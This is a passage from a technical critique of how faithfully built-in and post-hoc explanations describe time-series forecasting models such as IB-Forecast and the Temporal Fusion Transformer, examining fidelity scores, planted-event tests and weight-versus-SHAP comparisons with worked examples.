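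CVTA computes its attention weights from the identity of each variable, the time since its last measurement, and whether measurements exist, but not from the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore get the same weights, even if one is critically ill and the other is recovering. For a patient with dangerously high lactate, Joshi and Hauskrecht connect the largest weight, 0.22 on bicarbonate, with the body's attempt to balance acid in the blood. The link is medically sensible, but the patient's lactate and bicarbonate levels did not affect that weight.

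### The fidelity test of IB-Forecast

Zheng and colleagues tested the built-in explanations of several forecasters in one test, including the Temporal Fusion Transformer and their own IB-Forecast. IB-Forecast bases its forecasts on the few patches of data that its open gates let through, plus background information that it always keeps. The test used 1,024 windows from each of three datasets and a horizon of 96 steps.

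For each window, they counted the patches with open gates, which made up 14–20% of the input on average. For every explanation, they deleted that amount of the top-scored input, then separately kept only that amount, and measured how much the forecast changed each time. To put different models on one scale, they divided both changes by the change from deleting the whole input. The fidelity score is the scaled change from deleting the top-scored input (comprehensiveness) minus the scaled change from keeping only that input (sufficiency). For example, if deleting everything changes the shop's forecast by 40 units, deleting the top cells changes it by 36, and keeping only those cells changes it by 4, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

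| Explanation | Model it explains | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gates | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Dynamask | IB-Forecast | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| Exact contributions | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
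| Patch contributions | PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Variable and attention weights | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

Occlusion replaces one patch at a time and records how much the forecast changes. It was the best post-hoc method on two of the datasets, but TIMING and integrated gradients both beat it on the weather data.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's −1.478 is its comprehensiveness of 0.798 minus its sufficiency of 2.276. Deleting the top-scored cells changed the forecast considerably, but keeping only those cells moved it more than twice as far from the original as deleting the whole window did. Either the top-scored cells included some that mattered but too few to reproduce the forecast, or the mostly blank window distorted the network's output.

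The model has no built-in score for a single cell, so Zheng and colleagues made one. They averaged the attention weights over the heads and the horizon, then multiplied each time step's average by the variable selection weights at that step. If last Saturday has an attention weight of 0.3 and the promotion has a selection weight of 0.2 on that day, the cell's score is 0.06. Lim and colleagues presented the two kinds of weight separately and did not propose this product. The product combines the weaknesses of both, because the attention weight applies to a position where the LSTM has already mixed in information from other time steps, while the selection weight applies only to the day's own variables. Averaging over 96 horizons also hides any differences between the attention weights for tomorrow's forecast and those for the forecast four days ahead.

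Zheng and colleagues also used the reduced network, without the parts for static and known future inputs, from their accuracy comparison. They left out the quantiles, added a step that normalises each window, and trained on squared error. Their score is therefore evidence about one way of combining the weights in a reduced network, and little evidence about whether, for example, the full model's weights on planned promotions are right.

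### What the fidelity score rewards

The comparison gave IB-Forecast several advantages, including the rule for filling in deleted data. When a gate closes, IB-Forecast replaces the patch with the usual seasonal pattern at the window's own level, and the test fills in deleted data for IB-Forecast the same way. Deleting a patch whose gate is already closed therefore does almost the same thing the model already does. IB-Forecast's sufficiency was only 0.07–0.13, probably above zero because the gate network runs again on the altered window and may open slightly different gates. Other models were tested with fill-in values that played no part in their design.

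The test also held each window's average and standard deviation fixed. This prevents a deletion from shifting the whole forecast, but it hides the influence that patches with closed gates have through these two numbers. The test would miss the effect in the earlier example, where a sales figure of 400 in such a patch raised the forecast by changing the average.

Zheng and colleagues applied the post-hoc methods only to IB-Forecast, while each rival's built-in explanation described that rival's own model. The table therefore compares the open gates with occlusion, but it does not show whether occlusion would have explained the Temporal Fusion Transformer better than its weights did. It also has no random scores for that model, so we cannot tell whether −1.478 is worse than chance. The gradient methods were at a further disadvantage because gradients cannot pass through gates that are either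 open or closed. These methods explained a smoothed version of IB-Forecast, but the test scored them on the real one.

DLinear shows most clearly that the score measures more than faithfulness. Its contributions are exact, because each forecast is a sum of past values multiplied by known weights, yet it scored only 0.387 on ETTh1. Suppose a forecast of 100 units is the sum of 10 units from each of ten past Saturdays. If the test selects only two Saturdays, deleting them changes the forecast by 20 units, and keeping only them changes it by 80. The score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, although the explanation is exact. A model that takes 50 units from each of two Saturdays would score 1.0 with an equally exact explanation.

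A high score therefore requires both a faithful explanation and a model that relies on few inputs. Training pushes IB-Forecast, but not DLinear, to rely on few inputs. A fairer test would compare each explanation's score with the best score that any selection of the same number of inputs could achieve on that model.

Zheng and colleagues also tested variants of IB-Forecast, keeping the model family and the fill-in rule nearly constant. On ETTh1, replacing the open-or-closed gates with soft gates, which can take any value between 0 and 1, cut the fidelity score from 0.96 to 0.62, while the squared error fell slightly, from 0.388 to 0.378. Soft gates let a little of every patch through, and the small amounts add up. If 8 of 56 equally large patches have gates at 0.9 and the other 48 have gates at 0.1, the 48 that look unimportant supply 40% of what gets through.

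This is the paper's strongest result for judging the Temporal Fusion Transformer, because that model's variable weights, attention weights and gates are all soft. A reader who looks only at the largest weights may therefore miss much of what the network used.

Two other versions of IB-Forecast show that neither a high fidelity score nor an accurate forecast is enough to show that an explanation works. Without the penalty that limits the number of open gates, the model opened all of them and scored 1.000, because an explanation that marks everything leaves nothing out. In another version, all the gates closed and the score fell to −1.000, but the squared error was 0.382, as good as the full model's.

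### A test with planted events

To avoid fill-in values, Zheng and colleagues generated artificial series in which they knew the relevant cells. Each window had four series of 96 steps, and each series had a 50% chance of containing an event that affected the next 24 steps. The event was either a 6-step pulse or a 24-step ramp. A third version, called the decoy, also contained a weaker, noisier copy of the pulse, which did not count as relevant. The table shows the probability that an explanation ranks a relevant cell above an irrelevant one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

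| Explanation | Pulse | Pulse with decoy | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast, open gates | 0.912 | 0.878 | 0.689 |
| PatchDecomp, patch contributions | 0.900 | 0.815 | 0.554 |
| IB-Forecast, occlusion | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.650 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer, weights | 0.549 | 0.493 | 0.515 |

The Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights were close to chance in all three versions, and Zheng and colleagues connect this with the findings of Jain and Wallace. This result is a better argument against the weights than the fidelity score because it involves no deletion or fill-in value. It would be stronger still with evidence that this network had learned to use the events, because if the network ignored the pulse, a weight of zero would be accurate.

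The artificial data also suit IB-Forecast, because the researchers built them from a level, a scale, a repeating cycle and a few events, the same parts that the model divides a series into. PatchDecomp's squared error on the pulse data was roughly half of IB-Forecast's, 0.16 against 0.30. PatchDecomp also scored better, 0.755 against 0.471, on a measure of how few irrelevant cells an explanation marks.

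With a weak penalty on the information that passes the gates, IB-Forecast selected the decoy and scored between 0.09 and 0.36. With a stronger penalty, it scored between 0.85 and 0.88. But if the model with the weak penalty really did forecast from the decoy, then the explanation that marked the decoy was faithful, and the test counted it as an error. Planted events show whether a model and its explanation together find the right cause, but they cannot distinguish a bad explanation from a good explanation of a model that learned the wrong thing.

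### Weights and SHAP on the same model

The most direct test would compare SHAP values with the built-in weights for a single trained Temporal Fusion Transformer. Lim and colleagues criticised SHAP without running it, and Zheng and colleagues did not include it among their post-hoc methods.

The nearest comparison on a forecaster comes from Li and colleagues' tests of NVExplain on MOMENT. Attention weights did worse than TimeSHAP on all four datasets, and worse than random scores on two. This is a reason for caution about attention in forecasters, but it doesn't settle how well the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights would do, because MOMENT's ordinary attention lacks the shared value table that makes those weights easier to interpret.

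To compare SHAP scores with selection weights on the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a researcher would first have to put them on a common scale, because SHAP scores have a sign and units, while selection weights are positive shares within a group. The researcher could add up the absolute SHAP scores for each variable, convert the totals to shares within the same groups, and compare the rankings. In the invented network, the promotion would rank last by weight, but switching it off and rerunning the network would change that day's mixture by 29 units.

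A disagreement between the rankings would not by itself show which was wrong, because SHAP's fill-in values can also cause errors. The researcher would also need to remove each ranking's top variables from the trained network's inputs, without retraining it, and see which removals change the forecast more. Using sales data with artificial promotions of known size would make the test stricter, provided the network's forecasts first showed that it had learned to use the promotions.
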